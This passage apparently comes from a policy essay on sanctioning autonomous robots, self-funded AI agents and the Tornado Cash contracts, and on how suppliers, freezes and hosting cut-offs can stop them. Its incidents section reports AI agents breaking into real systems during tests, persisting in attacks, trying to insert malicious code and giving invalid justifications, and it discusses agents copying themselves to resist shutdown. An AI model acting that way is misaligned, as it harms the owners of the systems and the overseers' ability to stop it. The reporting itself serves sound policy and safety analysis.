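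Koning makes a legal claim and a moral one. The legal claim is that the ruling seems to protect the robot, and the moral claim is that a government able to sanction the man should be able to sanction the robot too. The legal claim is weaker than it looks. The moral claim is stronger, but it supports putting Tornado Cash on the sanctions list less than it seems to in the story.

### Listing a killer

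*Executive Order 14024* (Biden, 2021) closely fits Koning's assassin. It authorises sanctions on any person responsible for killing or injuring an American, or a citizen of an allied or partner country, for the benefit of the Russian government. The order defines a "person" as an individual or an entity. A listing blocks any property the killer has in the United States or in American hands, and it bars Americans from giving him money, goods or services or accepting any from him. The order also ordinarily bars him from entering the country and lets the Treasury list his wife and adult children.

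The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Operatives and Entities* (2021) names nine Russians sanctioned by OFAC, eight of whom took part in the attempt to kill the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. The group followed him, broke into his hotel room, put a nerve agent on his belongings and tried to erase the evidence. OFAC listed most of the nine under an older order on weapons of mass destruction, because they acted for the FSB, Russia's security service. The assassination clause in Biden's order would not have applied, because Navalny was Russian.

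OFAC treated each of these men as a person, and his bank account or car as the property. Koning writes that OFAC's power is limited to property, but OFAC can list the assassin even though he isn't property. So the ruling that the Tornado Cash pools are not property can't explain why the law would treat the assassin and the robot differently.

### Four targets

OFAC can act under IEEPA only if there is a foreign person or country, some property, and a foreign interest in that property. No court has decided how these conditions apply to a robot or to an AI agent with its own money, so those two rows of the table are analysis rather than settled law.

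| Target | Is it a person? | Is there property? | Does a foreigner have an interest in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assassin | Yes, an individual | Yes, his accounts, car and shares | Yes, his own |
| The robot | Probably not | Probably, its body | Yes if the assassin still owns it or profits from it, otherwise perhaps not |
| An AI agent holding its own funds | Probably not, though someone behind it may be | Yes, the funds | Yes if a foreigner has a claim to the funds or profits, otherwise perhaps not |
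| An immutable contract | OFAC listed an organisation behind it; the appeals court did not decide | No, according to the appeals court | The trial court found one; the appeals court did not decide |

Property is the easiest condition for the robot to meet, because whoever captured it could keep other people away from it, sell it or melt it down. Nobody can do any of these things to the pools. Willett mentioned the power to destroy a vending machine as part of its owner's control, and one of his footnotes quotes John Locke, via an old dictionary, as writing that a man may even destroy the thing he has property in.

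It is much harder to call the robot a person. Biden's order doesn't define "individual". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the word ordinarily means a human being. That case concerned a different statute, but a court would probably read the order the same way.

The robot is not obviously an entity either. Steptoe's *Critical Tornado Cash Developments Have Significant Implications* explains that Judge Pitman counted Tornado Cash as an association because it was a "body of persons". One robot is not a body of persons, and a dozen robots working together wouldn't be one either, because each would already have to be a person. If the assassin had put the robot in a company's name, though, OFAC could list the company.

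The robot's lack of personhood matters only if no foreigner has an interest in it. The assassin may still own the robot even without the keys, and OFAC's broad definition of an interest would probably include a share of the robot's earnings. In either case, OFAC could list the assassin and treat the robot as his blocked property whenever it entered the United States or came into an American's possession. It would be harder to argue that Russia has an interest in the robot merely because Russia's critics die, since benefiting from a killing doesn't give someone an interest in the weapon.

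The robot falls outside IEEPA only if the assassin has given it up and no other foreigner or foreign company has an interest in it. An American who sold such a robot a battery might not violate sanctions, but he could go to prison for helping with a murder if he knew what the battery was for. Biden's order may fill part of this gap, because it lets the Treasury list people who materially support the assassinations it covers as well as people who support a listed killer. OFAC could argue that a foreign battery supplier had supported an assassination, without having to decide what the robot was.

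A real but small gap remains, and the Tornado Cash ruling did not create it. Even if Willett had ruled for the Treasury, the abandoned robot would not be a person and the assassin would have no interest in it. Redefining property to include immutable code would therefore not solve Koning's problem. Congress would have to create a power to ban dealings with a machine whether or not anyone had an interest in it.

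An AI agent with its own funds raises much the same problem. Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) note in *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* that agents can already hold and spend stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. They would work out who is liable when an agent pays a sanctioned wallet by asking who funded the agent, who set its limits, who could have stopped the payment and who benefited.

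Some of the same facts would help show who has an interest in the money. If a Russian puts $200,000 into the agent's wallet and collects the profits, OFAC can list him and treat the coins as his blocked property. If he gives the money away for good and collects nothing, the coins are still property, but perhaps no foreigner has an interest in them.

WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated ‘Tornado Cash person’* reports that OFAC listed the organisation it saw behind the immutable contracts. OFAC never claimed that the contracts themselves were people. The contracts did not qualify as property, but OFAC would probably find that condition the easiest to meet for the robot.

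### A target that cannot change its ways

The moral claim depends on what sanctions are for. OFAC describes their ultimate goal as changing behaviour. An article from Fordham Law, written about two months after the first Tornado Cash listing, argues that immutable software is therefore the wrong kind of target. It compares three targets that OFAC had sanctioned: Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader; Putin's yacht *Graceful*; and one of the Tornado Cash pools. Khamenei and Putin could order an end to the conduct the US objected to. The staff of the mixer Blender could have changed how they ran it. The pool is only code, which can't know that it is on a list or respond to an incentive.

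The yacht can't respond to an incentive either, but sanctioning it makes sense because Putin might want it back. The Fordham argument depends on whether a human behind the target could act differently. The article accepts that sanctions might have worked on the pools before May 2020, when the developers could still change them. Nobody can change the robot once the assassin has thrown away the keys.

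A program that nobody can rewrite may still react to events. A chess program moves its queen out of danger without anyone changing its code. A robot that weighed consequences might postpone a murder that would end its supply of spare parts. That would depend on how the assassin had built it, and he would have good reason to build one that didn't bargain.

The assassin might not bargain either. In *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, the political scientist Thomas Biersteker and the economist Peter van Bergeijk discuss research on United Nations sanctions aimed at particular people, groups or activities. They report that these sanctions were effective 10 percent of the time when meant to force a change in behaviour, and 27 percent when meant to restrict a target or send a signal. They consider strongly ideological targets almost impossible to coerce, and would try to restrict a group like al-Qaeda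 instead.

These figures do not measure how assassins respond to sanctions, but few people can have expected the FSB officers who poisoned Navalny to resign because they lost access to US banks. Even the Fordham article cites a news report that called the sanctions on Khamenei "almost entirely symbolic", since he neither travelled abroad nor kept assets in the United States. If OFAC could list only targets that were likely to change their behaviour, it would have to remove many humans from its list.

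The robot's inability to change is a reason to keep other people away from it, because it would go on killing. Its case differs from that of a listed person who dies, which Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* gives as one possible ground for removal from OFAC's list. A dead person can no longer change either, but death also ends the danger.

The robot's immutability makes it difficult to remove from the sanctions list. OFAC's guide to removal petitions gives examples of changed circumstances, including resigning from a post, dissolving a company and ceasing all sanctionable activity. The robot can do none of these, so it would stay listed until it broke down or someone destroyed it. That would be a serious objection to listing the pools, because honest people want to use them, but it matters much less for a robot that only kills.

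### Supplies, warnings and condemnation

Sanctions can also deprive a target of what it needs, even if the target doesn't understand them. The assassin and the robot both need poison, but the assassin also needs money and plane tickets, and the robot needs electricity and spare parts. If the robot's suppliers refuse to sell to it, it will eventually stop.

An AI agent that pays for its own server can run out of money in the same way. Enzer and colleagues report that Tether, which issues a dollar stablecoin, worked with US law enforcement to freeze about $344 million in wallets linked to Iran's central bank. Tether did not need the bank's cooperation and would not need an AI agent's cooperation to freeze its wallet.

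Tornado Cash's pools have no budget and buy no supplies. The Ethereum network runs them whenever someone pays the network fee. Sanctions can deprive North Korea of other people's deposits to hide its own among, but they do this by scaring those people away, not by cutting off resources the software needs. In this respect, the robot is more like the assassin than like Tornado Cash, so it poorly represents the software that prompted Koning's comparison.

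A listing also warns people whom to avoid. The UK Government (2026) includes isolating a target among the purposes of its sanctions. A warning can work even against a target that never changes, if people can recognise it. A bank can ask the assassin for his passport, but a shop assistant might be unable to tell the killer robot from another robot of the same model delivering groceries. A blockchain address is easier to recognise than a robot because it is unique and anyone can check it against the list.

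The greater difference is what people lose by obeying the warning. Nobody has an honest reason to do business with a robot that only kills, but many people had honest reasons to use Tornado Cash. The Dutch court that convicted one of its founders estimated that almost 30 percent of the ether deposited in it came from hacks. A robot that poisons critics three days out of ten and delivers medicine on the other seven would be a closer comparison.

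Most people would still want to stop that robot, but they would look for a way to keep the deliveries going and would count the harm to patients who went without medicine against the ban. Laundering money is arguably less serious than murder, so a ban on a mixer would justify less harm to bystanders, but Willett noted that North Korea uses laundered cryptocurrency to pay for its nuclear and missile programmes, which could kill far more people than one assassin. How much harm a ban justifies depends on how much of that money a listing would stop.

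Sanctions can also express condemnation. When OFAC listed the nine Russians on the first anniversary of Navalny's poisoning, its director, Andrea Gacki, said the US was acting with Britain "to again condemn the Kremlin's use of a chemical weapon". Her message was mainly about the Kremlin. Biersteker and van Bergeijk think such messages carry more weight when the government accepts some cost to its own people. They add that sanctions seldom make their targets feel ashamed, but that neighbours shunned some people the UN had listed for financing terrorism.

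A robot has no neighbours whose good opinion it might lose, so condemning it would make about as much sense as condemning a landslide. The blame belongs to the assassin and anyone who sent him. If OFAC knows who they are, listing them expresses that blame better than listing the machine. If nobody knows who built the machine, listing it might at least warn the next builder that Americans will refuse to supply his machine even if he discards the keys that control it.

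### Breaking the robot

Governments often sanction a person because anything stronger is impossible or illegal. American police can't arrest an assassin who stays in Moscow. A presidential order from 1981 forbids US officials to take part in assassination, so they may not kill him in return. If he comes to the United States, he is entitled to a lawyer and a trial, and a jury may acquit him.

The robot has none of these protections. If the police find it attacking someone in Chicago, they can smash it, and an engineer can examine the wreck for clues about who built it. The police don't have to give the robot a trial, though they may have to answer to an owner who contests the seizure or wants compensation.

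Sanctions law also permits some actions against property, such as selling it, that nobody may take against a person. OFAC can freeze an assassin's assets, and under its *Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022) it can have blocked property sold and the proceeds put in a blocked account in the owner's name. The UK Government lists the detention of ships and aircraft among its civil enforcement tools, alongside warning letters and fines.

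"Legal safe harbor" is therefore an odd description of the robot's position. A gap in IEEPA might keep the robot off OFAC's list, but the police could still break it. This is the best reason for treating the two killers differently, and it supports treating the robot more harshly. This reasoning assumes that the robot has no interests. Someone who thought it could suffer would want limits on what the police could do to it.

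Being able to destroy the robot is less useful when it is abroad. American police can't smash a robot in Moscow, and a missile strike there would raise much the same problem of Russian sovereignty whether it targeted the machine or its maker. In that case, sanctions might be as useful against the robot as against the man, and I agree with Koning that the law should allow them. The pools are different because they have no physical body to seize or destroy.

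### What would justify different treatment

Anyone who wants the law to treat the robot like the assassin has to show that listing the robot would achieve something that seizing it, or listing its maker and suppliers, would not. Listing would pass that test for an ownerless robot in Moscow that depended on American spare parts. For a mixer, supporters also have to show that listing it would prevent enough harm to justify the loss to people like Tyler Almeida, who used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine. That question doesn't arise in Koning's story because his robot has no honest customers.

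Those who would treat the two differently can't rely on the robot not being property, since the assassin isn't property either. One reader of Moneyness commented that a program may fall outside the legal meaning of property and still be a worthy target. It also isn't enough to say that software can't change its behaviour, because sanctions seldom change the behaviour of humans. Defenders of different treatment have to show that some other measure would protect people about as well, or that the machine does enough good to justify leaving it alone. They can point to the police in the case of a robot in Chicago, but for Tornado Cash they have to rely on the value of financial privacy and on action against the people around the pools.

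## Whether any agent is in fact beyond reach

The police can stop a robot by breaking it. An AI agent has no body, but it runs on a computer that somebody owns, and the agent usually has to pay to use it. If suppliers of computing power can always cut an agent off, very few agents are beyond the law's reach, and Congress has less need to create new powers over them.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent's operator can still shut down its servers or its model, even if the agent has its own money. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that finding the hardware a rogue AI is running on could be very difficult or impossible. Both can be right, because a supplier can't refuse to serve an agent without knowing which customer is the agent.

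### What an agent depends on

An agent needs somewhere to run, money, a model to make its decisions, and a way to reach the outside world. The hotel agent whose owner died gets all of these from ordinary companies. An immutable contract needs much less, mainly a working blockchain and users who pay the network fee.

| Need | Who supplies an AI agent | What stops if they refuse | Who supplies an immutable contract | What stops if they refuse |
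|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place to run | A cloud company, or the owner of a private machine | The agent, unless a copy runs elsewhere | The computers that run the blockchain | Nothing, unless nearly all of them refuse |
| Money | Customers or a sponsor, and whoever holds or issues the funds | New purchases, once prepaid services run out | Each user, who pays the network fee | That user's transaction |
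| A model | An AI company, or nobody if the agent runs a downloaded model | The agent's decisions, until it switches models | Nobody, since it has no model | Nothing |
| Channels to the world | Website hosts, email and phone companies, exchanges | Dealings through that channel | Websites, relayers and exchanges | Convenient access, though users can still reach the contract directly |

Most of an AI agent's suppliers can refuse to serve it without going to court. A hosting company's terms normally let it suspend a customer for fraud or hacking without first finding out who owns the agent. A business that checks registration can turn away an agent whose credential has lapsed, and as Blycha and colleagues point out, revoking the credential doesn't require the agent's cooperation.

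Some suppliers are easy to overlook. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a company that keeps cryptocurrency keys in secure hardware and checks each payment against a set of rules before signing it. An agent that uses such a service can't spend anything if the company refuses to sign, even though the agent seems to have its own wallet.

### Suppliers who refuse

In November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose machines controlled several large *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers run from a central server. The providers acted without a court order, after a *Washington Post* reporter showed them what McColo's customers were doing. The world's spam fell by more than half almost overnight. A few days later, McColo got back online through another provider, briefly but long enough for one group of spammers to move to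 servers in Russia. Within months there was as much spam as before.

People arranged that move. An agent with no owner would have to find and pay for a new host by itself, after losing the server it was running on. Ending its hosting is therefore likely to work better than it did against the spammers, unless the agent has already set up a copy somewhere else.

An agent can suddenly lose access to its model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. Every agent built on those models, including those of honest customers, had to switch to another model or stop working. Withdrawing a model is therefore a poor way to stop one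 particular agent, and it would not affect an agent running on a downloaded model.

A single agent's money is easier to freeze. The program behind a stablecoin usually lets the issuer block any address, which is how Tether froze the wallets linked to Iran's central bank. Ether and bitcoin have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them this way.

To seize those, the police need the private key. In February 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized about 94,000 bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex, then worth about $3.6 billion. Investigators had used a warrant to search a suspect's online account and found files containing the keys. A similar warrant might work against the hotel agent if its key is on a rented server, but not if the key is stored where nobody can read it.

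Courts have also approved action against software whose operators nobody could name. In April 2011, the Justice Department sued thirteen "John Does" who ran Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. A federal judge in Connecticut let the government replace the control servers with substitutes, which ordered infected computers in the US to stop running the program. Coreflood started again whenever someone restarted an infected computer, so the substitutes had to keep repeating the order. In nine days, daily requests from infected American machines fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000.

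An ownerless agent poses much the same problem as Coreflood, and the court dealt with Coreflood without deciding whether the program was a person or who owned it. But the order worked only because Coreflood still took instructions from a server. The Tornado Cash pools accept no instructions to stop, so the same order would not stop them.

Perez doubts existing law is enough. He surveyed forty AI laws and other governance documents and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. He wants governments to have emergency authority to order a stop at the level of infrastructure, rather than depend on each company's choices.

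His study of 1,213 incidents of AI harm suggests that legal authority is only part of the problem. In about 80 percent of the incidents, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped an AI agent but didn't, what was missing was mostly technical capacity rather than legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but a court order is of little use to a company that can't carry it out.

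### How long $5,000 lasts

Suppose an agent has $5,000 and spends $40 a day on its server, its model and other services. With no income, it lasts 125 days. If it earns *r* dollars a day, where *r* is less than 40, it lasts 5,000/(40 − *r*) days. An agent that earns $20 a day lasts 250 days, and one that earns $40 a day can keep going indefinitely.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same break-even test, counting the cost of the model, tools, servers, transactions and failed attempts. The paper mentions one agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day. With that income, the agent in the example would last about 14 months.

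They also mention AI systems that cost about a dollar an hour to run. At $24 a day, the blogging agent would make a small profit if it had no other significant costs and could earn as much every week. That is a lot to assume from a single week, and a blogging platform could end the income by closing the agent's account.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues still saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods. One of their main figures, a 2.5 percent success rate on freelance projects, comes from a 2025 test and is a poor guide to what current agents can do. An agent that can do a programmer's work should be able to earn $40 a day if it can find customers. Cutting off an agent's funding may therefore work less reliably as agents get better at earning money, and governments may have to rely more on the companies that host them.

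### Freezing the money or ending the hosting

Now suppose the agent pays for its services 30 days at a time. By day 50 it has spent $2,400 on its first 60 days and has $2,600 left. If an issuer freezes all $2,600 that day, the agent can run for ten more days on services it has already bought. If the hosting company closes its account instead, the agent stops at once, but the $2,600 stays in its wallet.

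A freeze also misses any money the issuer doesn't control. If half of the $2,600 is in ether, the agent can spend $1,200 of that ether on another 30 days and run until day 90.

Ending an agent's hosting is usually the better way to stop harm quickly, but freezing its funds is better for victims who want their money back. Ending the hosting may even hurt those victims if the only copy of the agent's key was on the server. Some stablecoin issuers can cancel the frozen tokens and issue new ones without the key, but nobody can recover the agent's ether without it.

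Switching off an agent doesn't cancel the requests it has already sent, either. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. No reply arrives, so the business pauses the agent, but the payment provider may still complete the payment minutes later. A safe shutdown therefore requires knowing that no earlier request can still take effect and having a full record of what the agent has already done. A hosting company usually can't provide either, so whoever ends an agent's hosting should also contact its payment providers.

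The main weakness of shutting down an agent by ending its hosting is that the agent may copy itself. Qu and colleagues expect an agent to become hard to shut down once it can start new copies faster than other people can take them down. But copies cost money. If the agent with $5,000 gains one extra copy a day and each copy costs $40 a day, it spends $40 on the first day, $80 on the second, and runs out of money on the sixteenth. An agent that copies itself therefore depends less on any one host but needs much more income to keep running.

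If all the copies share a wallet, one freeze can affect them all. That is a good reason to freeze the money and end the hosting on the same day, since a surviving copy could otherwise move the funds.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests having cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms check who their customers are, to make it harder for a rogue AI to spread. As with registration, that would help only if most companies did it. Qu and colleagues note that some companies already sell access to models, and increasingly to servers, for cryptocurrency, and an agent would naturally turn to whichever of them did the least checking.

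### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents got into other people's systems in 2026. Each turned out to have an identifiable operator who could have switched it off, but some operators took months to find out what had happened.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it on. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic discovered three of the incidents by searching some 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. It discovered the fourth, from January, only after finding more transcripts in August.

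One of those models tried to buy a phone number but lacked the money. This slowed it down, but it carried on without the number. Another model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript.

Anthropic has notified the organisations affected and given METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation. There is no doubt about who ran the agents, but it is less clear how Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests should share the blame for the faulty set-up.

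The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed its own incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, three days after the behaviour began. Agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

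Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had left on GitHub, including accounts and material that later agents had already found and used. AISI needed GitHub's help to clean it up. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. Both organisations investigated why the model behaved as it did. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted and concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

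Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give a good reason for that conclusion. In their simulation of the test, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An operator therefore can't count on the agent to stop itself. They also warn that the invalid justifications models give could make monitoring harder, and an operator who doesn't notice a problem won't use the off switch.

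Australia waited much longer to learn what an OpenAI agent had done there. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine, and on 19 June it broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing old runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for the portal 29 days after that, at an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency didn't see the email until the following afternoon.

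OpenAI could have stopped its agent in June if it had been watching closely enough, but it is uncertain whether the company will have to answer for the breach in court. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. Hacking offences usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked the agent to break in. The agent was known to be OpenAI's, so this gap in the law does not come from software having no owner.

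In July, about 700 OpenAI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it didn't know whom to ask to switch the agents off.

### Agents that hold their own keys

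Some agents hold money that no human can spend. Such an agent creates and keeps its private key inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which speculates about agents that outlive their owners, explains that nobody, including the person who launched the agent, can extract the key or sign a payment in the agent's place.

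Its main real example is Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents have their own wallets and social media accounts. They issue digital tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents, some of which have come to behave differently from their predecessors.

No human has these agents' keys, which makes them independent in one important respect. A court can't order anyone to hand over the keys, so the method that recovered the Bitfinex money wouldn't work. In other respects the agents depend on people as much as the hotel agent does. The owner of the machine that holds the sealed chip can unplug it, a social media company can close the agents' accounts, and the agents need people to buy their tokens. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites a study of Spore.fun that recorded extinctions as well as survivals under market pressure.

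However, if the key exists only inside that chip, unplugging the machine could make the agent's funds impossible for anyone to spend. Its victims might then get nothing, even though the agent would be easy to stop.

People who launch such agents may also keep a financial tie to them. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which the developer shares the agent's wallet or takes part of its surplus. They expect agents with these arrangements to appear before agents that keep everything they earn, because developers want to make money. A victim can sue a developer who collects the profits.

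Xia and colleagues cite an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents had a combined market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. That figure reflects the market price of the associated tokens, and many of the agents may have had an ordinary company behind them.

No well-documented AI agent appears to have supported itself for long without a known operator. But an agent that nobody could trace would also be hard to document, so the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence against such agents than it seems. One of the unowned agents that Fagan imagines could look to its suppliers like any other customer who pays on time.

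The closest real example is Conficker, an older and much simpler program that spread across millions of Windows computers from late 2008. It was still running on hundreds of thousands of them a decade later, and nobody has publicly established who wrote it. It ran on other people's machines without paying, so there was no funding to cut off. Security researchers and internet registries blocked the web addresses from which it would have collected new instructions, which made it far less dangerous but didn't remove it. Each infected computer had an owner who could have cleaned it or switched it off, but most owners didn't know the program was there.

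An AI agent would be harder to hide on other people's computers than Conficker was, because a capable model needs much more computing power and the owner of an expensive machine is likely to notice that someone else is using it. Hiding will get easier as smaller models improve.

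## What the Tornado Cash sanctions achieved

OFAC kept the Tornado Cash pools on its sanctions list for more than two and a half years, although no authority can switch them off. The listing is therefore the best available test of sanctions on software that no one controls. Ethereum's records are public, so researchers could count deposits and withdrawals before, during and after the listing.

The sanctions might have stopped the code, driven away lawful users, driven away North Korea's hackers, or made the people who stayed easier to trace. Researchers know much more about the effects on the code and lawful users than about those on the hackers and tracing.

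### How far use fell

The most detailed study is *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It covers deposits and withdrawals from January 2020 to December 2023 in the four pools that accept ether, and compares the weekly averages before and after the listing on 8 August 2022.

Deposits fell from 1,184 a week to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of addresses making their first deposit fell from about 297 a week to 70. This is a rough guide to how many people were joining, since one person can have many addresses. The market value of the TORN token dropped by about 60 percent within days. It fell by only 40 percent when an attacker took over the project's voting system in May 2023.

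Other researchers report different falls, partly because they chose different starting points. The New York Fed's average goes back to early 2020, when few people used the mixer. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) gives monthly totals for just before and after the listing. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an audit by the blockchain data company Bitquery, gives quarterly totals up to August 2026. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) measures the dollar value of deposits over 957 days of sanctions.

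| Study | What it counts | Before | During | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownworth and colleagues | Average deposits per week | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Wahrstätter and colleagues | Deposits and withdrawals, July and October 2022 | 16,347 | 1,630 | 90% |
| Bitquery | Ether deposits, second and fourth quarters of 2022 | 22,498 | 3,004 | 87% |
| Liu and colleagues | Value of deposits | About $6.9 billion | About $2 billion | 71% |

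Some people kept using Tornado Cash after OFAC listed it, but use of Blender, a mixer listed three months earlier, stopped. Customers had sent Blender 351 bitcoin in the month before its listing, and Wahrstätter and colleagues found no transactions afterwards. They think this was probably because its website disappeared. Blender needed its operators, whereas anyone who knew how to reach the Tornado Cash pools directly could keep using them.

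### The people who build the blocks

An immutable contract runs only when someone producing a block on Ethereum includes a user's transaction with it. The people who produce blocks could therefore have made the pools useless by leaving those transactions out.

At the time of the listing, these people were miners. Ethermine, which had 22 percent of the network's mining power, went from producing about 203 blocks a day with Tornado Cash transactions to about 21 after the listing. Other large miners' numbers fell by 50 to 65 percent, at least partly because there were fewer such transactions to include. None of them stopped completely.

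On 15 September 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with *validators*, who lock up ether for the right to take part. Every 12 seconds the network picks one at random to propose the next block. Most validators take a finished block from a specialist *builder*, through a go-between called a *relay* (unrelated to the relayers who submit withdrawals). The validator sees who built the block and how much it pays, but not what is in it.

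Wahrstätter and colleagues found that in the first two months of this system, producers who left out Tornado Cash transactions made at least 46 percent of all blocks. On 14 October the share for the previous 24 hours passed 51 percent, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored*. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) gives an initial figure of more than 80 percent, but that figure covers only blocks that came through relays. The paper also found that every relay that promised to follow the sanctions let some forbidden transactions through. When OFAC changed its list that November, the relays were slow to update their filters, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of the field.

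These refusals delayed transactions. If a fraction *q* of blocks come from producers who refuse a transaction, and the rest accept it, the transaction waits for 1/(1 − *q*) blocks on average. At 12 seconds a block, the average wait is about 22 seconds if 46 percent of blocks come from producers who refuse, and a minute if 80 percent do. Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the same estimate for 80 percent in August 2022.

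Wahrstätter and colleagues measured how long transactions waited to enter a block by recording when each of 316.5 million transactions first reached a computer in Europe and comparing that with the block's timestamp. Tornado Cash transactions waited an average of 15.8 seconds in August 2022 and 29.3 seconds in November. Ethereum's change from miners to validators came in between and may explain some of this 85 percent increase. Ordinary transactions that paid similar fees and ended up in the same blocks are a better comparison, and they waited 8.7 seconds in November. The extra 20 seconds hardly matter to users of a mixer, who are safer if they leave their money in the pool for a while.

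Builders became much less willing to include Tornado Cash transactions a year later. Judge Pitman ruled for the Treasury on 17 August 2023, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had begun to leave them out. Brownworth and colleagues think the ruling persuaded them by making the law clearer. But prosecutors announced the charges against Roman Storm and Roman Semenov on 23 August, and some builders may have been reacting more to the risk of prison than to the ruling.

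From then until early December, one company, Titan Builder, made nearly all the blocks with Tornado Cash transactions among those built by the large builders in the study. Titan had built 10.6 percent of Ethereum's blocks since February. If it had been the only producer willing to include these transactions, their average wait would have been just under two minutes. If Titan had also refused, and producers of only 1 percent of blocks had remained willing, the average wait would have been 20 minutes.

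Brownworth and colleagues call this dependence on one builder fragile. A few companies could have made the mixer slow and annoying to use, but shutting it out completely would have required more than half of the validators to reject any block containing a Tornado Cash transaction, including blocks that others had built. Wahrstätter and colleagues proved that no blockchain of this type can protect a transaction against such a majority, but nobody seems to have tried to organise one.

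The block producers willing to include Tornado Cash transactions weren't earning more for taking the risk. Blocks with these transactions brought in lower fees than other blocks, even when the same builder made both. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that these producers acted on principle. Some may instead have been outside the United States, or believed that the sanctions didn't apply to block production. OFAC had never clearly explained whether they did.

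Block builders might be less willing to leave out sanctioned transactions after a future listing. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) proposes changing Ethereum so that a builder who leaves out transactions that others have put forward would lose the whole reward for the block.

### Why Willett and Koning could both be right

Willett wrote that the contracts "continue operating" despite the sanctions. Nine days after the ruling, Koning called the same sanctions "relatively effective" in Moneyness.

 

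Willett was describing the programs, and Koning their users. Koning's evidence was that use plunged and the amount of crypto in the mixer fell by more than half in the months after the sanctions. Bitquery's figures show a similar drop, from about 214,000 ether in the pools at the end of June 2022 to 88,000 at the end of September.

Even Willett's description needs a qualification, because Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze all the USDC in the pools. The contracts still ran, but they could not pay out those tokens. Nobody could freeze the ether in the pools.

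### Who left

Many lawful users probably left, though nobody can count them directly. Centralised exchanges normally know their customers' names, and Wu and Bear (2026) found in *Crypto privacy after sanctions* that the share of depositors who had received funds from one fell from about 14 percent before the sanctions to under 3 percent afterwards.

Some of that change may have come from lawful users hiding their deposits. Someone who feared that an exchange would close her account could move her ether to a private wallet first and deposit it from there. Still, the fall in new depositors suggests that many people avoided Tornado Cash altogether.

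Relayers left too, and they had more to lose because they ran businesses. Bitquery found that three of the largest stopped within days of the listing, and that seven of the ten largest never came back.

Some lawful users could switch to another service. Railgun, a privacy service that since May 2023 has checked deposits against lists of suspicious addresses, grew from 13 percent of mixer transactions on Ethereum in 2022 to about 70 percent in 2025. But Wu and Bear also found that average daily use of all Ethereum's privacy services was 48 percent lower during the sanctions than before. The listing seems to have frightened people away from services that OFAC had never named.

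The evidence on hackers is less encouraging for OFAC. Liu and colleagues found that attackers used Tornado Cash in 78 percent of Ethereum-related security incidents during the period they studied. That figure is a share of incidents by all attackers, so it doesn't measure how much money North Korea laundered.

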